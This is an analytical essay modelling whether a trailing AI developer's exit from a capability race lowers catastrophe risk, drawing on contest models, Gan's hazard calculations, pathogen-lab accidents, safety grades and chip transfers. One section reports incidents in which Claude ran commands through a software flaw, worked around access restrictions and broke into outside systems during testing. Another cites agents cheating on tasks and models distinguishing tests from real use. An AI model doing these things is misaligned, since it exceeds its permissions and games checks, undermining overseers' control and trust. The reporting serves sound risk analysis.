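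The gap between the top two teams also matters for safety. In both models, a weak third contestant has no effect when everyone's strength is known, and the strongest contestant's exit can intensify the contest. If three teams had capabilities of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.45 at enmity 1, the leader's safety would be 0.5 and the risk 50 percent. If the leader quit, perhaps because it thought the technology too dangerous, the other two would be only 0.05 apart and the risk would rise to 95 percent. In the earlier example, the leader's exit lowered the risk from 70 to 50 percent because the remaining two teams were further apart than the original top two.

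However, the total of the bids does not measure danger, because under winner-only risk the precautions a losing team has given up harm nobody. In that respect the safety model is closer to an ordinary auction, where only the winner pays. The models also differ in the second-ranked competitor's chance of winning, which is a quarter in the all-pay example and zero in the safety model if capabilities are known. The exclusion result is therefore a better guide to how much money and effort a race consumes than to how likely it is to end in disaster.

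The models also differ when two contestants are tied for second place. Baye and colleagues analyze an auction with valuations of 2, 1 and 1, which has many equilibria. If both weaker bidders compete in the same way, the strongest bids about 0.45 on average. If only one of them competes, the average is 0.5. So the exit of one of two equal challengers could make the strongest bidder try slightly harder. In the safety model, the exit would not change the leader's caution, because the other challenger would be just as close behind.

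*An Explicit Solution for the Two-Bidder All-Pay Auction with Arbitrary Type Distributions* (2026) studies bidders whose exact valuations are uncertain. Weakening one of two evenly matched bidders always lowers the expected total payment, but weakening a bidder that is already behind can raise it, because the stronger bidder may increase its payments by more than the weaker one cuts its own. A laggard that falls further behind without dropping out therefore won't necessarily reduce the pressure in such a contest.

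*Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) shows that the exclusion principle fails when higher spending only improves the odds of winning, as in a lottery. Gale and Stegeman show that a politician who can change the rules can collect more by keeping the strongest bidder in and requiring it to win by a set margin than by excluding it.

A handicap improves safety if it falls on the runner-up rather than the leader. In the first example, anything that set the runner-up back by 0.2, such as a cut in its supply of chips, would widen the gap to 0.5 and reduce the risk from 70 to 50 percent without anyone leaving. A rule that set back only the leader by 0.2, without directly requiring it to be safer, would shrink the gap to 0.1 and raise the risk to 90 percent.

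## If every developer creates risk, an exit removes a source of it

Under every-contestant risk, a losing team's carelessness can harm everyone, so a trailing team that quits removes the danger of its own experiments. Its exit makes the world safer even if the same rival wins and nobody else becomes more careful, provided the race doesn't last much longer as a result.

### Adding up the hazards

Let h_i be the cumulative hazard that developer i creates over the whole race. The chance of disaster is

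1 - exp(-(sum of h_i))

Suppose developers A, B and C create cumulative hazards of 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10. The total is 0.19, which gives a 17.3 percent chance of disaster. If C quits at the start and the others carry on as before, the total falls to 0.09 and the chance of disaster to 8.6 percent.

If C is the most careful of the three, with a hazard of only 0.01, its exit still cuts the risk from 9.5 percent to 8.6 percent. Under winner-only risk, the safest developer's exit raised the risk because its chance of winning passed to more dangerous rivals. In the additive model, A and B run all their own experiments whether or not C stays, so C's exit only removes the risk from C's experiments.

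So to justify staying in, a developer has to reduce its rivals' hazard by more than it adds, even if it is safer than they are. If C's hazard is 0.01, it would have to cut A and B's combined hazard of 0.09 by a ninth to break even. If C's hazard is 0.10, it could not break even if it made both of them perfectly safe.

Developer k's exit multiplies the world's chance of avoiding disaster by exp(h_k), where h_k is k's hazard. For a hazard of 0.10, the chance improves by about 10.5 percent, however dangerous the other developers are. But the gain in percentage points shrinks as the others become more dangerous. In the example, C's exit lowers the risk by 8.7 percentage points. In Gan's main scenario, where the risk is 75 percent, the exit of a company with a hazard of 0.10 would lower the risk by only 2.6 points, because the others would probably cause a disaster without it.

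An exit removes only the hazard still to come. If all three hazards in the first example build up evenly and the world reaches the halfway point unharmed, the remaining risk is 9.1 percent with C in the race and 4.4 percent without it. But hazard may not build up evenly. Gan assumes that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only the last 3 months of an 18-month race at full speed. On that assumption, a company that quit after 15 months would still avoid three quarters of the hazard it would have created by finishing.

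The same assumption makes a trailing company less dangerous if the race stops when the leader finishes. A company 3 months behind would be halfway along that path when the leader finished and would have created a quarter of the leader's hazard. In a field of three equally careful companies, its exit at the start would therefore remove much less than a third of the danger. In Gan's own model, however, every company continues to the finish.

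Gan attributes half of the hazard at full speed to training stronger models and half to having models in use. If a company quit but kept its existing model in use, it would remove all of its future hazard from training and part of its hazard from use, since the model would stop becoming more capable.

### Two reasons the hazards may not add up

The additive model can exaggerate the value of an exit if the laggard's work continues elsewhere. In Gan's main calculations, the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of companies, so each of three companies creates a third of it and each of two creates half. Gan uses this assumption to isolate the effect of competition on speed, not to estimate how much danger another company adds. Taken literally, it means that an exit removes no hazard unless the remaining companies slow down. That could be roughly right if the danger depends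 on how much research the whole industry does and the departing company's engineers and chips all go to its rivals.

Gan also considers a version in which each company adds a fixed hazard. Each of the three contributes about 0.46 to the total hazard of 1.39. If one left and the others kept the same speed, the total would fall to 0.92 and the risk would fall from 75 to 60 percent. Companies in the model can change their speed when the number of rivals changes, but the total risk still rises with every company added, from one to five.

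The additive model also treats developers' failures as independent, but they may have a common cause, such as a flaw in a method that everyone uses. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the technology is harmless and a 10 percent chance that every developer's hazard is ten times the figure in the first example. The average hazards are still 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10, but the risk with all three in the race is now 8.5 percent, and C's exit lowers it to 5.9 percent. The exit reduces the risk by 2.6 percentage points instead of 8.7 because, if the technology is that dangerous, A and B will probably cause the disaster without C.

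If developers' accidents share a common cause, every-contestant risk becomes more like frontier risk, where a laggard's exit removes no danger as long as it stays behind. A laggard adds the most risk when its accidents come from its own mistakes, such as poor containment or badly trained staff, rather than from properties of the technology that its rivals will also encounter.

### When an exit prolongs the race

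A and B face the same cumulative hazard with or without C only if C's exit doesn't change how long they race. If the race ends as soon as anyone succeeds, C's exit makes it longer on average, and A and B keep adding to the hazard during the extra time.

Suppose that developer i succeeds at a constant rate L_i per month and causes disaster at a constant rate h_i per month, and that whichever event comes first ends the race. Let L and H be the totals for all developers. (H is now a monthly rate, whereas earlier it was a hazard added up over time.) The race ends at a total rate of H + L, and disasters make up H of that, so the chance that disaster comes first is

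H/(H + L)

If developer k leaves, H falls by h_k and L falls by L_k. The chance of disaster goes down only if

h_k/L_k > H/L

Each side of this condition is hazard divided by progress towards ending the race. A developer's exit helps if that developer creates more hazard per unit of progress than the field as a whole does.

Let A, B and C have monthly success rates of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01, and let each create a hazard of 0.002 a month. H/L is then 0.075.

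| Who quits | Quitter's hazard divided by its success rate | Average length of race (months) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 11.6 | 7.0% |
| A | 0.050 | 22.7 | 9.1% |
| B | 0.067 | 18.5 | 7.4% |
| C | 0.200 | 13.5 | 5.4% |

All three developers create the same danger each month, but C's exit lowers the overall risk, while A's or B's exit raises it. C accounts for a third of the hazard but only an eighth of the chance of finishing. Without A, the race lasts almost twice as long, and the danger from B and C during the extra months outweighs the removal of A's hazard.

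If C's hazard is 0.0005 a month, a quarter of each rival's, its ratio is 0.05 against 0.056 for the field, and its exit raises the risk slightly, from 5.3 to 5.4 percent. In this example, C must be more than 3.5 times as safe as each rival for its exit to raise the risk. This threshold rises as a developer falls further behind, and a developer that can't succeed only adds risk, however careful it is.

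This is another form of the safer-laggard result. If developer i ends the race, the probability that it does so by causing a disaster is h_i/(h_i + L_i), which replaces the f used under winner-only risk. In the table's example, this probability is 16.7 percent for C, well above the overall risk of 7.0 percent. In the safer version, it is 4.8 percent, slightly below the overall 5.3 percent. When C leaves, its chance of ending the race passes to A and B, just as its chance of winning did under winner-only risk.

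The calculation that fits a real race depends partly on how predictable progress is. The computing power that Gan's companies put into research determines when they finish. A laggard that would finish after the leader therefore doesn't shorten the race, and its exit removes hazard without lengthening it. The ratio matters more when success depends on a lucky discovery that the laggard might make first.

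A time limit also favours exit. Suppose a treaty would halt the race after 24 months if nobody had succeeded. Even at C's lowest hazard, 0.0005, its exit would then lower the risk from 4.6 to 4.5 percent, because the limit would cut off many of the months that the exit adds to the race. The exit would raise the risk only if the limit exceeded about 44 months.

The formula assumes that the danger ends with the first success. Gan likewise stops counting hazard once a company reaches its final level of capability, reasoning that an AI better than the top human experts, if still under control, could help make its successors safe. If the losers kept working after someone won, an early win by C would not stop A and B from creating danger, so C would lose its main justification for taking part. The simple sum of hazards would then again be the better guide.

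Constant rates also leave out what safety researchers learn during the race. In Gan's main scenario, one more month before the finish adds about 0.026 to cumulative hazard through longer exposure, but the safety knowledge gained in that month subtracts about 0.108. On those figures, a longer race is much safer, so an exit that prolonged it could reduce risk both by removing a developer and by giving safety research more time. But Gan's extra month comes from companies advancing more slowly, and the benefit would not be the same if A and B kept racing at full speed and finished later only by chance.

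### Accidents in pathogen research

Research on dangerous pathogens has produced accidents for long enough that people have tried to calculate a hazard rate. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used records from high-containment US government laboratories to estimate that there is about one accidental infection per year for every 100 full-time workers. They put the chance that a worker infected with a highly transmissible flu strain would start a pandemic at between 5 and 60 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 0.05 to 0.6 percent chance of starting a pandemic for each year that one person works full time on such a strain.

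A rate per person-year suits the additive model because the total risk then depends on how many people do the work, whichever laboratory employs them. Closing the weakest laboratory in a field removes its person-years, unless its scientists do the same work at another laboratory. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who has made flu viruses more transmissible, disputed the estimate, replying that his laboratory's additional precautions made the danger far smaller. If he is right, laboratories differ so much that an average rate is a poor guide to the risk at any one of them, and the value of an exit depends on which laboratory closes.

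The anthrax leak from the Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk happened in April 1979, and researchers who later traced the victims confirmed at least 66 deaths. Emery-Xu and colleagues date the leak to 1982 and put the deaths at over 100. The United States, the Soviet Union's main rival, had renounced biological weapons in 1969, almost ten years before the leak. Its exit ended the risk of an accident in an American weapons laboratory but did not prevent the one in Sverdlovsk. Soviet biologists nevertheless cited the possibility that the Americans would catch up as a reason to put performance ahead of safety.

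The harm from a laboratory accident can also spread across the world. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite genetic evidence that the virus behind the 1977–1978 influenza epidemic probably came from a research laboratory. It may have escaped during vaccine work. If so, the epidemic shows how far the harm from an accident can spread, but it isn't evidence that a race caused the accident.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors model a race in which the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's influence on safety grows relative to the winner's, whether or not the two sides know each other's strength. A laggard's carelessness can therefore matter a great deal in a field like pathogen research, even when everyone can see that the laggard will lose.

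### Accidents in AI development

AI has no comparable record of accidents per person-year, but the leading companies have begun to publish individual cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on what it could access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world effects. They happened while Anthropic was testing Claude or using it internally, so none depended on Anthropic winning the race or even releasing a product.

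The company considered these cases much less serious than four earlier ones, which it examined in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each of those, Claude gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems during a test of its hacking ability. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and that OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

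These reports are a weak basis for estimating a hazard rate, because nobody knows how many break-ins of this kind to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the two have the same causes. The count also depends on the search. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or roughly one incident for every 47,000 records. That search missed a group of records, and Anthropic found the fourth incident only in August, seven months after it happened. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

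A company that searched less thoroughly might have reported no incidents, so the absence of similar reports from trailing developers is weak evidence that they have fewer accidents. The published cases show that accidents can happen at companies with large safety teams, and that a misunderstanding between a company and a testing partner can be enough to cause one.

### What safety grades show about trailing developers

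Without accident records for the laggards, the next best evidence is how carefully they appear to work. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published grades for nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts awarded the grades using evidence available by 3 June. The table gives each company's overall grade and its grades in three of the six areas assessed. Risk assessment covers how a company tests for dangerous abilities, current harms includes safety test scores and past incidents, and existential safety covers preparation for systems that match or exceed human ability.

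| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F | D- | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | No |
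| Mistral | F | F | F | F | No |

The three companies with the highest overall grades in the table also lead in capability. The experts found specific weaknesses as well as a general lack of information. At xAI they saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that would stop a release if a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no safety framework. The pattern fits the laboratory game in which participants who fell behind took more risks. But a company might also score badly because it is small or because its managers don't take the danger seriously. For example, the institute faults Mistral's leadership for playing down the risk.

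The grades are much less informative about hazard than they look. The institute relied mainly on public documents and acknowledges that it can't easily distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Four of the five companies with the lowest scores didn't answer its survey, which would have let them describe precautions that outsiders can't see. The experts couldn't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely publish that information. They also assessed some things that have little to do with accidents, such as whether a company had endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

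The grades also don't measure how dangerous a company's systems are. A careless developer with a weak system may create less hazard than a careful one with a strong system. As a rough guide, under Gan's assumptions, the hazard of each further step in capability at full speed grows ninefold from the start of the climb to the end. A trailing developer at the halfway point could therefore be three times as careless as a leader near the top and create no more danger with each step. No one has measured whether the gap in care between, say, DeepSeek and OpenAI is larger or smaller than that.

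Still, the grades bear on the race-length condition, under which a laggard's exit does harm only if its hazard is low relative to its chance of success. In the worked example, C had to be more than 3.5 times as safe as each rival for its exit to do harm. The grades provide no evidence that any trailing company is that much more careful than the leaders. A laggard could also create little hazard because its systems are weak, but weak systems reduce its chance of success, which makes the condition harder to meet.

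A company's practices can also change before a race ends. In the half-year since the institute's previous grades, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. A grade describes a company at only one moment, but an estimate of the hazard that its exit would remove has to cover the rest of the race.

### Tests of released models

Testing models directly avoids the problem of undisclosed practices. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, publishes results for 78 models. One of its tests measures how often an AI agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, compared with 8.0 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The rates for two models from the same leading company differed by more than a factor of two, so it is hard to assign a company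 a single level of danger.

In Gray Swan's November 2026 public competition, participants tried to make models break their safety rules. They succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and in 11.4 percent against the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst in the tracker.

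These are rates of failure per attempt, so estimating the hazard would also require knowing how often people make such attempts and how much damage a success does. The rates also cover only finished products, so they don't show whether a company contains its unreleased models properly. Even for finished products, they may be too favourable. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

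An exit also removes less risk when the developer has released open-weight models. A company that runs its models only on its own machines can switch them off when it quits. But DeepSeek and Mistral have published the weights of many of their models (the numbers that a user needs to run them), and people who have downloaded copies can go on using and modifying them whatever the company does. If either company left the race, that would prevent accidents with models it had not yet released, but the hazard from copies already in circulation would remain.

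## How the remaining developers respond when risk is shared

If C leaves a race in which every developer creates risk, the risk from C disappears, but A and B can change their pace and precautions in response. Models of races with shared risk suggest they would usually become somewhat more careful, though under some conditions they would speed up.

### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states that each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. As in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety, but here the better performer doesn't always win. If the two states' performances are k1 and k2, the first state's chance of winning is

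exp(m k1)/(exp(m k1) + exp(m k2))

where m is decisiveness. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning at m = 5, 73 percent at m = 10 and 88 percent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as Armstrong and his co-authors assumed.

Decisiveness can rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell how far extra effort would advance a programme, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. In the model, higher decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because the same cut in safety improves a developer's odds of winning by more than it would at lower decisiveness.

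Decisiveness also affects whether a laggard should reveal how far it had got. Knowing more about rivals tended to increase risk in the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this depends on decisiveness. At a capability range of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, states that know each other's capability are safer than states that know only their own, as long as decisiveness (m) is below about 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 percent chance of winning. The case for leaving quietly is therefore stronger late in a race, when small leads matter more.

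A trailing developer that exaggerates its strength can provoke a leader that would otherwise feel safe into moving faster. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans responded by building long-range missiles quickly. In 1961 they discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with their own 40. If the Soviet Union had credibly abandoned its programme in 1957, the Americans would have lost a rival they believed to be much stronger than it was.

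### When the loser's carelessness counts

The basic version of the model assumes winner-only risk, but real races often involve many tests by both sides. In the space race, for example, an American satellite launch failed in December 1957, shortly before the first success. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore let both states' precautions affect the chance of avoiding disaster:

overall safety = g × winner's safety + (1 - g) × loser's safety

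The weight g ranges from 1, where only the winner's safety counts, down to 0.5, where both developers' safety counts equally. This g is unrelated to the one used earlier for the average risk of a quitter's replacements. If the winner's safety is 0.8 and the loser's is 0.4, the risk of disaster is 20 percent at g = 1 and 40 percent at g = 0.5.

That example holds both safety levels fixed, but the states also become less careful as the loser's weight grows. The clearest case is the one in which neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. Both then choose the same safety level:

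s = K[g + (1 - g)(1 - E)]

up to a maximum of 1. K depends on the capability range, enmity and decisiveness, but not on g.

The bracketed expression measures how much a state gains from its own precautions. Its safety counts with weight g if it wins and 1 - g if it loses, and if it loses it values the rival's safe success at only 1 - E. At an enmity of 0.9, the bracket is 1 when g = 1 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.55, when g = 0.5. With g = 0.5, the state would lose as much ground by being careful as it would with g = 1, but it would get only 55 percent of the benefit. If its safety was 0.8 at g = 1, it falls to 0.44, and the risk rises from 20 to 56 percent.

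This is the public-good effect, in which each state does less to prevent disaster when more of the benefit goes to its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to a similar pattern in air pollution. Since 1985 countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxides, because a country that cuts sulphur keeps more of the benefit.

The selection effect concerns which states take the risks. It doesn't affect the 0.55 figure, because states that know nothing about capabilities all behave alike. When each state knows only its own capability, a weak state expects to lose. If its enmity is below 1, it has some reason to be careful, because its own accident could spoil a rival's success, which it values a little. Moderately strong states then take the most risk, and they win more often than weak ones. When both states' capabilities are public, the loser is usually weaker and less careful,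 so giving the loser's choices more weight raises the risk.

Both effects make the race more dangerous as the loser's weight grows. But if enmity is low enough and the loser's weight is high enough, weak states choose complete safety. A laggard that does so creates no danger itself, so its exit would not directly reduce the risk.

### What removing the loser would imply

Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states take part in the race and leave the decision to stay out to future research. Removing one of the two states from their model would end the race, and the other would choose complete safety because it had no rival. That result is far too optimistic for a laggard's exit, which leaves the leader and the runner-up still competing.

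Extending the no-information formula to three states shows the effect more clearly. Suppose the capability range is 1, enmity is 0.9 and the best performer always wins. The table compares winner-only risk with a version in which every contestant's safety counts equally.

| Whose safety counts | Risk with three states | Risk with two states |
|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's | 63% | 44% |
| Everyone's, equally | 85% | 69% |

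When everyone's safety counts, having two states in the race instead of three roughly doubles the chance of avoiding disaster, from 15 to 31 percent. When only the winner's safety counts, the chance rises by about half, from 37 to 56 percent. States respond proportionally more under shared risk because, with fewer of them, each accounts for a larger part of overall safety and so gains more from its own precautions. These figures compare races that start with different numbers of states, so they don't measure the effect of a known laggard dropping out.

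The model also averages the contestants' safety, whereas the earlier additive model summed their hazards. If a winner with a safety level of 0.4 faces a loser at 0.9 and both count equally, overall safety is 0.65. If the loser drops out and the winner's behaviour doesn't change, overall safety falls to 0.4. A careful laggard's exit can therefore raise the risk in this model, while in the additive model it can do so only by prolonging the race or changing how the others behave. Averaging makes sense if the contestants divide a fixed number of dangerous tests. The additive model is more suitable if each contestant runs its own tests regardless of how many others are doing so.

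### What a month's delay costs a company

Gan gives each company a separate hazard and calculates how the companies respond to one another. Three identical AI companies each choose what share of their computing power to use for making models more capable. Each uses another 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A company that puts less computing power into capability research finishes later, which lowers the total hazard in the main scenario.

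Gan defines the value of a month as the reduction in hazard from taking one more month. When all three companies spend half their computing power on capability research, cumulative hazard would fall by about 0.083 if they all took a month longer.

A company that delays alone gets only a third of that reduction, about 2.75 percent, because its rivals' systems are as dangerous as before. The delay also costs it about 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 percent comes from profits arriving a month later and 2.5 percent from a lower chance of winning the commercial prize. The costs and benefits balance, so no company has a reason to change its speed.

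The value of a month therefore has to be above 8.25 percent, three times the private cost, before a company will slow down. Gan calls this threshold the hurdle and divides it into three parts:

- discounting, meaning that later profits are worth less: 0.25 percent
- the hazard borne by others, which the company ignores: 0.5 percent
- the contest for the prize: 7.5 percent

Ignoring the others' danger also triples the contest's part, which is one reason that part is so large. If a common rule slowed all three companies together, none would lose ground to a rival and all would become safer. The hurdle would then be only 0.25 percent, and the companies would accept a much slower pace.

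### One company slows almost to a stop

Gan fixes the share of computing power that one company spends on capability research and calculates how the other two respond. In the most extreme case, that share is only 0.06 percent, the level that a common rule would set for all three. The other two cut their shares from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three adopted the 0.06 percent share, the risk would be 6 percent, so one company acting alone achieves 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would.

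| Research by the slower company | Rivals' research | Risk if one slows | Risk if all slow | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

Most of the benefit comes from removing the slower company's systems. If its rivals had stayed at 50 percent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 percent. Their response accounts for only about 4 percentage points of the 18-point drop in risk.

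The slowest company in the table would take 69 months to finish, compared with about 20 for each rival, so it has only about a 1 percent chance of winning the prize. This is close to dropping out, except that the company nearly stops at the start of the race, without having fallen behind.

### Three companies become two

Gan also calculates that if there are only two companies from the start, they put 11 percent of their computing power into capability research, take about 28 months to finish and have a 53 percent risk of catastrophe. That risk is only 4 percentage points lower than when one of three companies nearly stops, but the reason for the reduction is different.

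Because this calculation uses Gan's assumption of a fixed industry hazard, the entire fall from 75 to 53 percent comes from the two remaining developers slowing down. Each now accounts for half of the hazard instead of a third, so its own delay improves its safety more.

If each company has its own hazard, removing one company also removes its hazard, but the remaining two have less reason to slow down. Gan gives a formula for this case. The last row of the table applies it to two companies, using a research share and risk interpolated from his published results.

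| Version | Private cost of a month's delay | Part of the original hazard each company controls | Hurdle | Research | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | 2.75% | 1/3 | 8.25% | 50% | 75% |
| Two, industry hazard fixed | 2.5% | 1/2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Two, hazard fixed per company | 2.5% | 1/3 | 7.5% | about 34% | about 55% |

Each company's private loss from delay is about 2.5 percent whether or not a competitor drops out. The hurdle is twice that loss (5 percent) if each company controls half of the hazard, and three times that loss (7.5 percent) if each controls a third.

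When each company's hazard is fixed, the results are very close to those for the near-stop. Losing the third company's hazard accounts for the fall from 75 to 60 percent. The remaining companies' slower pace accounts for the rest of the decline, which is about a third as large.

The two versions give similar totals in this scenario, but an exit the remaining companies didn't notice would help only if each company has its own hazard.

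### When rivals speed up instead

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). This is more optimistic than the result of Gan's model, in which competitors may speed up.

When a company slows down, its rivals become more likely to win, which affects how much they gain from going faster in two ways. A rival with a small chance of winning gains more from a further head start as its chance approaches one half. But a rival that is more likely to win also has more at stake, so a given improvement in its odds adds proportionally less.

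Which effect is larger depends on how the prize compares with a company's basic value, meaning what the company would be worth without winning. If one of N equal companies slows down slightly, the others also slow down when the prize is more than N(N - 2) times the basic value, and speed up when it is less.

How rivals respond to a slowdown depends on whether the ratio of the prize to a company's basic value is above a threshold. With two companies, the threshold is zero, so the other company always slows down too. With three, the threshold is 3, exactly the ratio Gan assumes, so a small slowdown by one company doesn't change its rivals' speed and only a large one makes them slow down. With four, the threshold is 8, so if the ratio is still 3, a slowdown by one company makes the others speed up.

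An exit can have the same effect. Suppose each company carries a fixed hazard and one of four equal companies quits. Each remaining company's chance of winning rises from 25 to 33 percent, and the share of its computing power used for research rises from a little over 40 percent to 50 percent, by interpolation from Gan's figures. The risk of catastrophe still falls, from about 83 to 75 percent, because the company that quit no longer adds its hazard.

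### The effect of a real laggard

All the companies in Gan's calculations start out equal, so none of them is a true laggard. But his formula for a company's gain from speed works for any chance of winning, p. With the prize worth three times a company's basic value, a one-month head start raises a company's expected payoff through the contest by

7.5 percent × 3p(1 - p)/(1 + 3p)

The gain is largest when p is one third. The table applies the formula to the example race, in which A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 percent chances of winning. It assumes that a quitter's chance passes to the others in proportion to their existing chances, as in Gan's contest.

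| Who quits | A's gain from a month's head start | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| C | 1.7% | 2.5% | |
| B | 0.8% | | 1.9% |
| A | | 1.3% | 2.4% |

C's exit gives A, the leader, slightly less reason to hurry and barely changes the incentive of B, the runner-up. B's exit affects A much more. This resembles the result for winner-only risk, where only B's exit made A more careful, but here C's exit matters a little because luck gives C some chance of winning.

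These figures show only the immediate change in incentives, before A and B react to each other. But they suggest that the remaining companies would respond less to a laggard's exit than to a near-stop by one of three equal companies. An equal company's exit frees up a 33 percent chance of winning for the others, whereas C's frees up only 10 percent. If so, C's exit would help mainly by removing C's own hazard.

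### How far the numbers can be trusted

Gan describes his figures as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates. The 18-month race, the 75 percent risk and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set how strongly a head start affects the prize so that the companies would put exactly 50 percent of their computing power into research. If a head start mattered half as much, all three would put only about 8 percent into research, and the risk would be 49 percent before any company dropped out.

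The incentive to race also depends heavily on how dangerous the technology is. At a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the value of a month is 1.7 percent at the same research share, compared with 8.3 percent in the main scenario. If a full-speed race would take less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes 50 percent a stable choice. The drop from 50 to 35 percent was therefore found under one set of assumptions, and Gan doesn't report how it changes under others.

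The companies also have few ways to respond. Each picks one research share for the whole race, so it can't slow down when it sees a rival quit halfway through. Its safety research stays at 5 percent of its computing power, so it can become more careful only by going slower. A real company that felt less pressure might instead move some chips from capability research to safety. Gan shows that requiring every company to devote 25 percent to safety research would lower the racing risk from 75 to about 54 percent, even though the companies would also put more into capability research.

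### Where a quitter's staff, chips and customers go

In Gan's model, each company has its own computing power, which is lost if the company drops out. In practice, someone else will probably use its chips. Suppose that one of Gan's three companies quits and the other two each take half of its chips. If they still spend half of their computing power on capability research, they finish in about 16 months instead of 18. With hazard fixed per company, the risk is about 65 percent, compared with 60 percent if the chips go unused. The transfer cancels about a third of the direct benefit of the exit.

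The companies in Gan's model would not use the extra chips that way. They care about when they finish, and the model leaves out the revenue they earn from customers along the way. So a company with more chips would spend a smaller share of them on research and finish at the same time as before. A real company has to give up revenue to do more research. If it is short of chips, extra ones let it increase both.

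In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of extra resources on risk depends on how many firms are left. UChicago Harris explains that when few firms remain, they can use the extra resources for more safety work as well as faster development. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists who built the model, suggests both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

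In 2024 several smaller AI developers stopped or scaled back building their own models, and larger companies gained mainly their staff. In March Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's employees, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. In June Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and many of its staff. In August Google rehired the founders of the chatbot company Character.AI, which then relied more on other developers' models. One of the founders, Noam Shazeer, became a technical leader of Google's Gemini models.

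Some of Adept's engineers went to Amazon, which was itself behind the strongest developers. They may have helped it catch up, which would give the leader more reason to hurry.

The best-documented transfer of chips comes from a developer that has not fully quit. SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, and in May it agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, puts the rent for the Colossus 1 data centre at 1.25 billion dollars a month. SpaceX had planned to train its own Grok models there but had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres.

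According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Bloomberg, Colossus 1 was more than 10 miles from the other sites and the connection was too slow. It also contained a mix of older and newer chips. When many chips train one model together, the fastest have to wait for the slowest, so adding Colossus 1 could have held back the newer data centres. SpaceX decided the site was worth more rented out. Chips of little use to a laggard can therefore be very useful to a leader, which makes a transfer more likely than the laggard's own results would suggest.

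The capacity Anthropic rented in the deal eased a shortage. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, describes how the company had been limiting its subscribers' use of Claude at busy times because demand was growing faster than capacity. Inheriting a customer would have worsened the shortage in the short run, although the customer's payments could help buy more chips later. Even if Anthropic used all of the rented capacity to serve customers, this could free other chips for research.

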